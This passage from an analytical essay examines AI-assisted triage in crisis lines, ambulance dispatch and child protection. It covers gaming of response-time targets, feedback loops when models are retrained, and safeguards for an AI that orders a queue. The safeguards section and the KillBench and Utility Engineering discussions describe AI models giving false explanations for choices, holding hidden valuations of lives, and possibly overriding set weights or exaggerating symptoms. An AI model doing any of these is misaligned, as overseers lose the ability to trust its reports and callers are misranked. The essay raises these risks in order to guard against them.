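A service that can't stop people from exaggerating may start to disbelieve them. Brenman and colleagues watched a triage doctor interpret a patient's graphic message about vomiting blood as "testing the boundaries" to see whether the doctor would call back. Another doctor skipped the next free appointment and gave a later one to a woman who asked for help twice a week, hoping she would learn to manage more by herself. Both doctors may have judged their patients correctly, but vomiting blood can kill within hours, and someone who really is vomiting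 blood would write much the same message.

Exaggeration by a frightened person isn't fraud. Fraud means deceiving someone to get something you know you aren't entitled to, but a person with a new chest pain doesn't know how ill they are, and there is no correct score out of ten for pain. Some of Dorata and colleagues' interviewees said they exaggerated because they thought it was the only way to be understood properly, and given how the questionnaires worked, they may have been right. When the software misses an urgent caller, that caller corrects the mistake by using the words that raise a caller's priority. If the 15 missed callers learned those words at the same rate as everyone else, four or five of them would reach a counsellor in about half an hour instead of nearly five hours.

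Someone who wants advice about a rash and claims to have chest pain wrongs the people they overtake, but staff have to act before they know whether a caller is exaggerating. Suppose the invented service trains staff to spot exaggerators after 30% have learned the words. Staff correctly suspect 80% of the 243 exaggerators and wrongly suspect 10% of the 175 callers whom the software would have flagged anyway. Few people could judge that accurately from a couple of sentences. In total, staff suspect about 212 callers, of whom eight or nine are urgent.

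| Mean wait in minutes | Believe every flag | Suspects join the back group | Suspects form a middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent callers wrongly suspected (8 or 9) | 29 | 221 | 35 |
| Urgent callers never flagged (15) | 289 | 221 | 289 |
| Honest non-urgent callers, never flagged (567) | 289 | 221 | 289 |
| All urgent callers (100) | 68 | 69 | 63 |

Moving callers suspected of gaming to the back of the queue saves honest callers more than an hour each, but it doesn't help urgent callers as a whole, because shorter waits for those the software missed are offset by longer waits for the eight or nine whom staff disbelieved. Urgent callers do better if suspects go in a middle group, ahead of callers who were never flagged. This order also follows from the cμ rule, because about 4% of suspects are urgent, compared with 2.6% of callers who were never flagged.

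The middle group makes 567 truthful people wait behind 194 who weren't truthful, and some people will learn that exaggerating gets help sooner. This is a real harm, and in a clinic handing out routine appointments it might be reason enough to reject the middle group. In a crisis queue, I would give it less weight than the risk of leaving someone in a real emergency for three and a half hours because of how they sounded. Suspicion is also unlikely to fall evenly, because "severe mental illness" is a phrase patients have learned to use but also an accurate description of some people's condition.

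### Reports made out of malice

Someone who exaggerates their own symptoms wants help, but someone who invents a story about a neighbour's children wants the neighbour to suffer and isn't harmed by the lie. In Allegheny County, if a caller alleges abuse instead of neglect, the county sends an investigator regardless of the family's score, and the report may count against the family the next time someone reports them.

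A child-protection agency can fairly penalise a person who knowingly makes a false report, though a suicide line could never do the same to a desperate texter. But the agency can't safely ignore a report just because the caller has an ulterior motive. A bitter former partner may be the only adult who knows what goes on in the house. The agency therefore has to judge the danger to the child separately from the caller's character.

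### Staff who choose the code

Staff often game a system for the same protective reasons as callers. A call-taker may hear something alarming in a caller's voice, but the script gives the call a low code. Choosing a slightly different answer to one question would bring an ambulance sooner. This overrides the script, but in the record the call-taker appears to agree with it. A service that makes open overrides awkward or risky should expect more of these hidden ones, and will find it harder to learn where its script is wrong.

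Allegheny's screeners could do something similar, and some reran the tool with altered details. Staff can also lower codes, as nurses did when they assigned triage levels to suit the number of free beds. This serves the department instead of the patient, and managers may have encouraged it.

### Eight minutes in England

The best-documented gaming in emergency care came from a government target for English ambulance trusts to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005 the result counted towards a public rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% in time got no stars, and its chief executive might lose their job. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how trusts responded.

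| | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts meeting the eight-minute target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Worst trust's share of calls reached in time | 42% | 57% | 67% | 56% | 68% |

Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England but no star ratings. It kept missing the target and lowered it to 65% and then 60%. Scotland was also below 60%, and Northern Ireland managed 51% in 2005–06. English trusts hardly improved their eight-minute performance on less urgent calls, which did not count towards their star ratings.

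Some of the improvement in English response times existed only in the records. A health inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, plotted each trust's response times. The number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but some trusts had a bulge just before eight minutes and a gap just after. The inspectors used the number of calls in the eighth minute to predict the number in the ninth, and in most of the suspicious cases the actual number fell outside the range that chance could explain. About a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand. One trust had a spike at every whole minute because staff were rounding their entries.

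The inspectors estimated that the worst corrections added at most 6% to a trust's performance, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the target did speed ambulances up. They were more troubled that each trust set its own definition of a category A call. The share of calls in the category varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if a crew could get there in time, or moved it out afterwards, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

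Moving late calls out of category A is an efficient way to cheat. Suppose a trust has 100 category A calls and reaches 70 in time. If it reclassifies seven of the late ones, its figure rises from 70% to just over 75% (70 out of 93), though no ambulance has gone faster. Reclassifying calls afterwards falsifies a statistic, but doing it before dispatch is worse because it undertriages people for living too far from an ambulance station. Seattle's exemption of nurse-ordered ambulances from its time standards affects the figures similarly, whatever the motive, because those waits no longer count.

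Exposing the misrecording did little to stop it. In 2006, after whistle-blowers went to the health service's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 trusts had misrecorded response times. Some started the clock late, and some changed a call's urgency to match the speed of the response. At Wiltshire, which the inspectors had already named among the worst offenders, control-room staff altered nearly 600 category A times between April 2005 and July 2006.

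The eight-minute target also distorted dispatching, even where nobody falsified response times. Some trusts allegedly kept ambulances in towns to reach more calls in time, at the expense of rural patients. Trusts also sent more vehicles than a call needed and then stood the extras down, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services*, so crews were tied up on journeys that helped no one. A later reform gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening, as Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes. England's current standards for the most urgent calls use an average instead of an eight-minute cutoff, so recording 8:10 as 7:59 gains almost nothing, but moving a slow call to another category still improves the average. Where software assigns the category, one person could do this to thousands of calls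 by changing a threshold.

### Stopping the clock in emergency departments

In 2009, New Zealand set its hospitals a target that 95% of emergency patients should leave the department within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for gaming in records from four hospitals between 2007 and 2012. If the last digits of recorded stays were evenly spread, about one in ten patients recorded as staying 360 to 369 minutes would be at exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital, 24% were.

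All four hospitals also moved patients to short-stay units, where their time no longer counted towards the target. At one, 24% of all emergency patients in 2012 had a recorded stay of about 15 minutes or less, largely because staff sent people referred by their family doctor straight to such a unit. That can be good care, but it improved the emergency department's figures by including patients who had never really been there. The share of patients for whom that hospital met the target rose from 55.5% to 97.8%. Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming grew after the real improvements had been made, and blamed senior managers' strategies more than front-line staff.

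England's A&E target gives hospitals four hours to admit, transfer or discharge patients. Hospitals last met it nationally in 2013–14, and in 2025–26 they dealt with 74.9% of patients in time, against a goal of 78% for that year, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). Patient Safety Learning reports that NHS England planned to improve performance partly by concentrating on "near miss" breaches, in which patients wait slightly more than four hours. Critics said this favoured easy gains over reducing the very long waits that do most harm.

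Under a time limit of this kind, a patient's priority rises as the fourth hour runs out and then collapses, because a ten-hour wait makes the four-hour figure no worse than a five-hour wait. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) wanted any bonus for four-hour performance to depend on 12-hour waits too, with hospitals disqualified if anyone waited 24 hours. It also wanted payments to reward performance over quarters and years, to discourage short bursts of effort. The next scheme offered trusts a share of £80 million and included a 12-hour measure, but it rewarded performance in a single month, March 2026, as the college complained in *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026).

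## Feedback loops in the data the system learns from

A feedback loop exists when a system's past decisions shape the data it later learns from. Developers retrain a triage model from time to time on what happened to recent callers, which depends partly on where the old model put them in the queue. The service's records can therefore be misleading even when nobody has manipulated them. The loop can push a score up or down, depending on how the earlier decision affected the caller and what the service recorded.

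### Outcomes recorded only where someone acted

A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to explain selective labels, outcomes that appear in the data only because of a decision-maker's choice. Similarly, a child-protection agency can confirm maltreatment only in families it investigates.

Suppose an agency gets 1,000 reports from schools and 1,000 from neighbours, and 100 children in each group are suffering abuse or neglect. Screeners trust schools more, so they investigate 600 school reports and 200 from neighbours, choosing within each group no better than chance. Investigators confirm maltreatment of 60 children in the first group and 20 in the second. If developers count every other child as safe, the rates in the data are 6% and 2%, and the next model will score school reports three times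 as high. Screeners who follow it will visit even fewer of the families that neighbours report. Scores will stay too low for families whom staff seldom check, even if the agency collects more data of the same kind.

Leaving out the uninvestigated families can make scores too high. Suppose screeners picked the 200 neighbours' reports because the callers sounded frightened, and 50 of those children were being maltreated. A model trained on those reports, with no record of the caller's voice, would give every neighbour's report a risk of 25%, when the true figure is 10%. Allegheny's developers trained on investigated reports, according to data the ACLU obtained.

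Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that agencies had left an earlier report uninvestigated for most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that selective labels also make a new model hard to test, because the only data available come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

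### Danger signs that fast help makes look safe

When a crisis service responds well to a danger sign, callers with that sign come to less harm, so a model trained on their outcomes will rate the sign as mild. Its scores are then too low for the people the service helps most. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that warns of septic shock. If doctors give fluids and a steroid early and the patient's blood pressure never falls, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, so effective treatment makes the software look less accurate.

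*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) measures this effect on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. It uses two models trained to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. One learned from all the calls, and the other learned only from calls that staff had not investigated, so it estimated what would happen if nobody stepped in.

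The researchers then checked how each model scored children whom the county had later placed in foster care. If staff had investigated only the half of calls that each model scored highest, they would have turned away nearly 50% of those children using the model trained on all calls, and 27% using the other model. The model trained on all calls had an area under the curve for predicting placement of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.62 for the other. It had learned that families like these rarely come back to the hotline, probably because investigators had already dealt with them. Yet it did better on the usual test, which compares predictions with what happened.

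A score of 0.62 is still weak, and the better model relies on the untestable assumption that the records contain everything that made screeners investigate. Neither model was the county's own tool, which predicts removal rather than a new report. But the study shows that the error is large enough to matter in a real queue.

### Two signs that trade places

Low-ranked callers can come to harm because they waited, and their records then make them look at higher risk than the people who were helped first. Fast help can also prevent harm to high-ranked callers, which makes their risk look lower. Together, these effects can reverse the ranking when the system learns from the records.

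Suppose a service gets 2,000 urgent calls a year, 1,000 with sign S and 1,000 with sign T, and can respond fast to half of them. Calls with sign S end in harm 30% of the time if help is slow and 5% if it is fast. For sign T, the figures are 10% and 2%. The service starts by taking calls in order of arrival, so half of each group gets fast help. At the end of each year, developers retrain the model only on that year's results.

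| Year | Who gets fast help | S callers harmed | T callers harmed | Total | Ranking for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of each | 175 | 60 | 235 | S first |
| 2 | S | 50 | 100 | 150 | T first |
| 3 | T | 300 | 20 | 320 | S first |
| 4 | S | 50 | 100 | 150 | T first |

The service gets its best possible result in year 2, but that year's records lead developers to abandon the ranking that produced it. In year 3, 250 of the 300 dangerous callers the model seems to have overlooked come to harm only because they waited. Over a good year and a bad one, an average of 235 people are harmed each year, exactly as many as under first come, first served. The model the service paid for has therefore not reduced harm.

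Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated retraining can make a person's score swing between two values. Each new score depends on the last, because a higher score brings more help, which reduces the harm recorded in the next round of training data. Roughly, the scores settle if raising a score by one point lowers the resulting harm by less than a point, and keep swinging if it lowers the harm by more. A ranked queue is especially prone to swinging, because a tiny change in score can move someone from the front to the back.

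Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model, chiefly that a small change in the model causes only a small change in people's outcomes. The stable model is accurate for the outcomes that occur when people act on its predictions, so further retraining doesn't change it.

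A score can settle at a stable value and still lead to poor care. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score can settle at 30%, because doctors who see that score give partial treatment, which leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The score would pass every accuracy check, but the patient would face three times the risk that would remain after full treatment.

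### Predictions that come true because staff believed them

Sometimes a service withholds help because it expects the help to fail. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to predict survival and offers an artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When developers retrain the model on data that includes these deaths, it predicts 0% for such patients. The machines may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital's records can't show this because none of them received one.

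A crisis queue that puts first the people who would gain most can also produce records that support an outdated ranking. In the one-ambulance example, caller A lost out because A had only five points to gain. Suppose a new drug would now cut A's risk of death from 40% to 10%, but only if a crew arrives quickly. Patients like A still come last and die at the old rate, so the records keep supporting the old ranking. The model continues to underestimate how much quick help would benefit them, and unlike the S and T rankings, this one never flips back.

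An accurate model can still create a harmful feedback loop. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model even better at separating long from short survivors.

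The paper also proves that if a model's predicted risks match actual outcomes both before and after doctors start acting on it, the model has been useless for their decisions, because outcomes have not changed. The proof covers only a simple case with two types of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, but the warning applies to any service that cites good accuracy after launch as evidence of benefit.

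### Records that raise the next score

An investigation, an arrest or a stay in a public clinic leaves a record, and a model that counts such records will score the person higher next time. A higher score brings more contact, which leaves more records. The ACLU describes families with such records as "marked in perpetuity". As a result, scores are too high for people already known to public agencies, compared with equally risky people who are not.

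*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a feedback loop in which one police officer covers two areas. A visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with odds proportional to the crimes logged there so far, and any crime the officer finds changes the next day's odds. In the long run, the officer always goes to the area with the 11% rate. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting figures and early luck, and the officer never learns from the data that the rates are the same.

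Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing, because residents report them wherever officers are sent. In simulations with drug-crime data from Oakland, the split of patrols between areas was still wrong. Child protection agencies get most of their cases from outside reports, and about three quarters of those reports come from teachers, police, doctors and others legally required to report. Their feedback loop is therefore probably weaker than in the policing model, unless those people look harder at families with a record.

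In the Colorado trial, scores built on past child-protection records seem to have reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, which is evidence against assuming the worst about systems that learn from such data. But 16 months is too short to show the effects of several rounds of retraining.

In an ambulance or crisis-line queue, a higher score gets someone help sooner, so the same loop harms different people. It favours people with a long history of calls over a man who has never asked for help, because his empty record makes him look safe.

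### Better records, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to record when help arrived. With response times from year 1 of the S and T example, developers could see that S callers came to harm in 30% of slow cases and 5% of fast ones, and T callers in 10% of slow cases and 2% of fast ones. They could then rank the groups by how much fast help reduces harm, which is 25 percentage points for S and eight for T, and S would stay first. By year 2, however, no S caller waits, so the new data can't show what happens when help for S is slow. Real services keep some urgent callers waiting on busy nights, but staff hurry the cases that worry them most, so those who wait tend to be milder cases and delay looks safer than it is. Staff also have to record the times honestly, which did not happen at some English ambulance trusts.

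An agency can also correct for how often it investigated each group. Ensign and colleagues discard some of the crimes found in the areas that police visit most, so that extra visits don't count as extra crime. In the school and neighbour example, the agency would divide each group's confirmed cases by the chance that a case in that group was investigated. Both 60 divided by 60% and 20 divided by 20% give 100, the correct number for each group. This correction works in the example only because screeners chose at random within each group. It also fails for types of family that nobody visits, and gives unreliable estimates for types that staff rarely visit.

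Another option is to measure people's condition before help can change it, as Spangler and colleagues did when they judged dispatchers' choices by the vital signs taken when the crew arrived. Treatment can't affect that measurement, but waiting can, because a patient who has lain on the floor for three hours may be worse than when the call came in. A text line could use the texter's answer to the counsellor's first question about suicide, which is a closer measure of the initial danger than whether a supervisor later sent the police.

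Hospital and death records include people the service never acted on. Grimon and Mills linked the agency's files to hospital data for the whole state, so they could count injuries among children nobody had investigated. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, trained ambulance risk scores on hospital admission, critical care and death within two days. Linking records is expensive, reduces privacy and is impossible for anonymous texters. It also misses harm that never reaches a hospital, so families who avoid doctors look safer than they are. Hospital records can also reflect how quickly the ambulance came, so linking alone would not stop S and T from trading places.

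### Leaving some of the order to chance

A hold-out is a randomly chosen group whom staff handle without the score, so that developers can train the next model on people it didn't affect. Suppose the invented service in the S and T example handles 5% of its callers, 50 with each sign, in arrival order. Half the callers with each sign get fast help, which moves 25 fast responses from S callers to T callers. Six more S callers and two fewer T callers come to harm, a net increase of about four people a year. Yearly retraining without a hold-out harms 85 more people a year on average than keeping S callers first.

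The group can't be too small, because with 25 slow callers of each kind, chance alone would make S look no more dangerous than T in about one year in 20. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen group size, the method's total loss grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. A service eight times as large would have about four times the total loss, or half as much per caller.

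Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to use a hold-out, because a hold-out limits the harm from bad predictions to a few people, while the alternatives spread it over everyone. In their example, pregnant women in the hold-out miss a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, but their doctors still examine them and can prescribe aspirin. A held-out caller with sign S has more to lose. The caller can't consent, and loses a place at the front of the queue that the service knows would lower their risk by 25 points. Staff would also have to be free to override the arrival order when a held-out caller sounds in danger, and each override makes the group less random. A hold-out is easiest to defend when the service has real doubts about its current ranking, as it does before a new model goes live. A trial that hides the score at random,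 like the Swedish one, also creates a comparison group.

Drawing lots only between people with nearly equal scores does much less harm than drawing lots across the whole queue, and it still lets the service learn how waiting affects similar people. Arrival order gives weaker evidence, because people who call at busy times wait longer and may differ from those who call at quiet times. But the lottery shows only the effect of small differences in waiting near one point in the queue, so the service can't use it to learn what would happen if S callers waited as long as T callers.

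Fairness is another reason to order close cases by random draw. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, point out that equally accurate models often give the same person different scores, so which of two close cases ranks higher may depend on which model the developers happened to keep. In a standard dataset for predicting income, 95% of people had recorded features that matched those of both high and low earners. The same mistake can also be repeated across services. If an ambulance service, a hospital and a crisis line all bought one company's model, someone it wrongly scored as low priority could be ranked too low in all three queues.

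Jain and colleagues go further and favour Broome's weighted lottery even when claims are far from equal. If one S caller and one T caller compete for a fast response, a lottery weighted by their risks would put T first a quarter of the time, and about four more people would come to harm per hundred such pairs than if S always went first. That may be acceptable when employers choose whom to interview, but not in an emergency, where the service has good evidence that S callers are in more danger and T callers will still get help later. Even in a near-tie, staff should draw lots only after asking any quick question that might separate the two callers.

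### Freezing the model

A service can avoid the feedback loops that retraining causes by keeping its model fixed. If it keeps the ranking from year 1, S stays first and 150 people a year come to harm instead of 235. But the model slowly goes out of date as illnesses, treatments and the words people use change. Keeping it fixed also doesn't correct errors already in its data, and a family's records can still pile up and raise its score.

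Freezing therefore requires regular checks for drift, a change in the relationship between signs and harm. But if the share of S callers who come to harm falls from 30% to 5%, the cause could be drift or good service. Liley and colleagues attribute the trouble with simple retraining to confusing the two. Measuring accuracy doesn't distinguish them either. In the S and T example, a model that puts S first has an area under the curve of 0.64 on year 1 data. In year 2, when the model works perfectly, the area falls to 0.41. In year 3, with T first and twice as many people harmed, it is 0.24. A manager who replaced any model scoring below 0.5 would discard the good ranking along with the bad one.

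Two more useful checks are to compare harm among callers who waited equally long and to count everyone harmed, whatever their score. The count would have distinguished the good year, when 150 people were harmed, from the bad one, when 320 were. A flu epidemic or a staff shortage can also raise the count, so a service would need a hold-out or a trial to be sure that the ranking caused the increase.

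## Safeguards for an AI that sets the order

An AI that sets the order of a crisis queue will misjudge some callers however well its developers train it, so a service needs rules that limit the harm from each mistake. The rules below are for a system that can question callers, rescore them while they wait and move them in the queue by itself. Most of the rules take staff time, and the invented service with one counsellor gives a rough idea of how much.

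### Moving people up, moving them down and closing cases

The AI should be free to raise anyone's priority, but a person should confirm before it lowers anyone's. Suppose the AI rereads the messages of the 175 flagged callers and proposes to send 50 of them to the back, three of whom are urgent. If it acted alone, those three would wait more than three hours instead of 21 minutes. The callers still flagged would each wait about a minute less, and the callers already at the back would wait about 11 minutes less. If the counsellor spends a minute checking each of the 50 and keeps the three urgent callers in place, the callers at the back save about five minutes instead of 11. Losing those six minutes is a small harm compared with making three urgent callers wait more than three hours.

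The rule also pushes priorities up over time, because the AI can raise a caller's priority instantly, but lowering it takes a counsellor's time. The top group can then grow too large to be useful, as level 2 did for children with mental-health problems. A service should therefore track the share of callers in its top group and set aside staff time to review those callers when the share grows.

On a child-protection list, where a higher place is a burden, a person should confirm any move up or down. On a crisis line, the AI can move a texter to the front by itself, but a person should always approve sending the police.

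The AI also should not close a case alone. It effectively closes a case when it transfers a caller to a nurse line, marks a call as a duplicate or treats a silent texter as gone. The service then learns of a mistake only if the person calls back. Services will be tempted to let the AI close cases, because removing callers shortens the wait for everyone else. If the AI closed one call in ten by itself in the invented service, the mean wait would fall from 180 minutes to 85. If the counsellor spent two minutes confirming each closure, it would still fall to 90. On a non-emergency line, the caller can confirm the closure instead, for example by agreeing that the call is only about a storm.

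### While people wait

The service should recheck people while they wait, because their condition can get worse. In the invented service, about eight unflagged callers are waiting at any moment. Rechecking each of them for two minutes every half hour would take 32 minutes of a counsellor's time per hour.

Software can ask waiting callers whether anything has changed and whether they have any of the listed danger signs, without using a counsellor's time. It should move people up if their answers are worrying, and alert a member of staff if someone doesn't reply, since a caller who has collapsed can't answer. If a recheck caught a missed urgent caller after half an hour, that caller would wait about 50 minutes in all, compared with an average of 214 minutes for callers at the back of the queue. The drawbacks are some false alarms, annoyed callers and time spent chasing people who had only put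 the phone down.

Reassessing everyone who reaches a waiting cap covers people the rechecks miss, but it takes a lot of staff time if a person does every assessment. With a four-hour cap in the invented service, spending two minutes on each caller who reached it would lengthen the mean wait for all callers from three hours to about four. The AI should do the first assessment and pass on to a person anyone whose answers are worrying or missing.

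The AI must not be able to reset the clock on a caller's wait or stop it by reclassifying the caller, as staff at some English ambulance trusts did to meet a target. If most callers have waited longer than the cap, sorting them better won't help much, and the AI should alert a manager who can call in more staff.

### Asking one more question, and admitting doubt

When the AI is unsure about a caller, it should ask the question most likely to change their place in the queue. Suppose an ambulance service gives priority to anyone above a 10% risk, and a woman who has fallen and hit her head is at 6%. The AI could ask her age, but the answer would not change her place. There is a 40% chance that she is over 80, which would raise her risk to 9%, and otherwise it would fall to 4%.

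The AI could instead ask whether she takes blood thinners, which make a head injury more dangerous. There is a 15% chance that she does, which would raise her risk to 24%. Otherwise, it drops to about 3%. The answer usually doesn't change her place in the queue, but about one time in seven it moves her to the front. Each question takes a few seconds, so the service should limit the number. If cardiac arrest is suspected, the crew should leave before anyone asks more questions.

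The AI should also state how sure it is, but a label alone achieves little. Swedish dispatchers followed low-confidence recommendations about as often as high-confidence ones. When the AI is unsure, the caller should be handled differently, perhaps with another question, a place in a middle group or a quick check by a member of staff. Putting callers in a middle group means those at the back wait longer.

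Language models' own estimates of their confidence are unreliable, as the tests on German hospital records found, so a service needs another way to detect doubt. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, propose two checks for models that rank people by comparing them in pairs. Suppose a model compares five texters. It puts P ahead of everyone and T behind everyone, but it puts Q ahead of R, R ahead of S, and S ahead of Q. No order fits the last three answers, so the places of Q, R and S depend on how the software breaks the circle. The coefficient of consistency counts such circles:

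ζ = 1 − (circles found ÷ most circles possible)

Five people can form at most five circles, so here ζ (zeta) is 0.8. The second check is to run the whole ranking again and compare the two lists with Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

If two of the ten pairs are in reverse order, τ is 0.6. Pokharel and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek on data about emergency patients and people seeking homeless services. Llama always did best on ζ and Qwen on τ, so a service that ran only one check might pick the wrong model. A model with a perfectly consistent bias passes both checks.

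### When the software fails

Software also fails, and staff may not notice. If the invented service's software failed on a quarter of calls, as Copenhagen's did, and unscored callers went to the back with those the AI judged non-urgent, urgent callers' mean wait would rise from 50 minutes to 87. If unscored callers formed a middle group instead, urgent callers would wait 52 minutes, but the callers at the back would wait 274 minutes instead of 204.

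A complete failure of the AI requires more preparation. Staff need a recent copy of the list that they can open without the AI, a script for sorting new callers by hand, and regular practice in using both. Urgent callers wait longer during every drill, but staff who never sort callers by hand will probably be slow and hesitant when they have to.

### Miss rates, disclosure and challenges

An average can hide a group whom the AI mostly misses, so a service should publish the share of seriously ill people the AI flagged, by group and by kind of symptom. Where numbers are small, reliable figures take longer to collect. If 40 urgent callers a year come from one group and the AI flags 34 of them, the true share it catches in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. Smaller services would have to pool several years of data or publish jointly. They would also have to record sensitive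 facts such as ethnicity and disability.

A quicker test is to alter records, for example by adding "requires interpreter", and see whether the urgency ratings change. Aljohani and colleagues count moves to a less urgent level separately from moves to a more urgent one. If the added phrase moved 5% of children down a level and 5% up, the average change would be zero, yet one child in 20 would wait longer for no good reason. In their tests, larger models' ratings were not reliably more stable, but further training of one small model cut the share of its ratings that such phrases changed from 16% to 5%.

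Callers should know that software affects their place in the queue. In Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls* (2026), Ryan Calo, who co-directs a technology policy group at the University of Washington, called it troubling that Seattle had not told its 911 callers about the software. Jevan Hutson, who directs the university's technology law clinic, does not oppose using AI on 911 calls but said that "the governance is not matching the stakes".

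A text line can disclose in its automatic first reply that it uses AI. An emergency phone service can't delay urgent calls with an announcement, so it should publicise the system in advance and perhaps send a text message after the call. The notice should explain how to reach a person and what to do if things get worse. It may put some people off, and others will try to work out what to say to move up the queue.

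The AI should also record a reason for each ranking: the facts it used, the score, the version of the weights and any change that staff made. A reviewer should be able to check these facts, because a model's own explanation may be false. *KillBench* (2026), from the AI company White Circle, asked 15 models to choose one of four people who were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality or religion. Models often wrote that they had chosen at random, yet some picked the same religion or nationality more than 40% of the time across hundreds of runs, when chance would give 25%. A service can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. If the AI ranked a man low because he was breathing normally, it should rank him higher when that fact is changed.

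A caller who is still waiting needs a way to challenge their place in the queue that works within minutes, such as a key or a word that brings a member of staff to look at the case. If everyone used it, the challenges would form a second queue, so the service might allow one per wait unless the caller's situation has changed. Families who complain afterwards need a record that shows a reviewer what information the AI had at the time.

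### The limits of the AI's authority

A body that the public can hold to account, such as the board of an ambulance service after public hearings, should set the AI's weights, the figures for how much harm waiting does to people with different conditions. Neither the model nor a shift manager with a target to meet should set them. The AI may move a caller up because of new information about that caller's danger, but not because it would give pain more weight than the board does.

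If the board has decided that a free crew should go where it does the most good, the AI should send it to caller B, even if its own analysis favours caller A, who is in more danger. It should report its disagreement openly. If it finds that the weights leave old people with broken hips waiting six hours on most nights, it should send the board the cases and an estimate of what changing the weights would do. Meanwhile, it can ask staff to override the order for a particular patient.

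Some people will wait too long while the board decides whether to change the weights. But if the software changed them whenever it was confident, nobody could say what rule the service was following, and one mistake would affect every caller that night.

The AI should never overstate a case to get someone help. For example, if a woman reports a tight feeling in her chest and the AI thinks the script ranks her too low, it should not write "crushing chest pain". The AI can raise her priority and give its real reason, whereas a frightened caller who exaggerates may have no other way to get help.

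An AI should not exaggerate a patient's symptoms. Its exaggerations would do more harm than one caller's, because it could repeat them for hundreds of people, and staff would soon discount everything it wrote, including the accurate summaries. It also should not record a milder symptom because the department is full. A personal assistant that calls an ambulance for someone should likewise pass on the symptoms as the person described them.

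### How language models value different lives

Weights from an accountable body are of little use if the model also applies weights of its own. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such weights by making language models choose, over and over, between pairs of outcomes. Some pairs offered to save different numbers of people in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the choices:

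U(N) = a ln(N) + b

A curve fitted to the model's choices estimates how strongly it prefers saving a given number of people in each country. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the model would be indifferent between saving people in one or the other. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny, when asked directly, that it prefers one country's people to another's.

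The curve can exaggerate such ratios. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. When a model's choices depend little on the number of people saved, a is small, and dividing by a small number turns a slight preference into a large ratio. A ratio of ten to one could therefore partly reflect the model's low sensitivity to numbers.

Other researchers object that the forced choice creates much of the preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o and added a "No preference" option. The model chose it every time, and the hierarchy came back when the researchers removed the option.

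Models' valuations also shift with the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes held up, but for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Rankings of human lives were among the least stable. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If the estimates were consistent, the difference between the prices of two items would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

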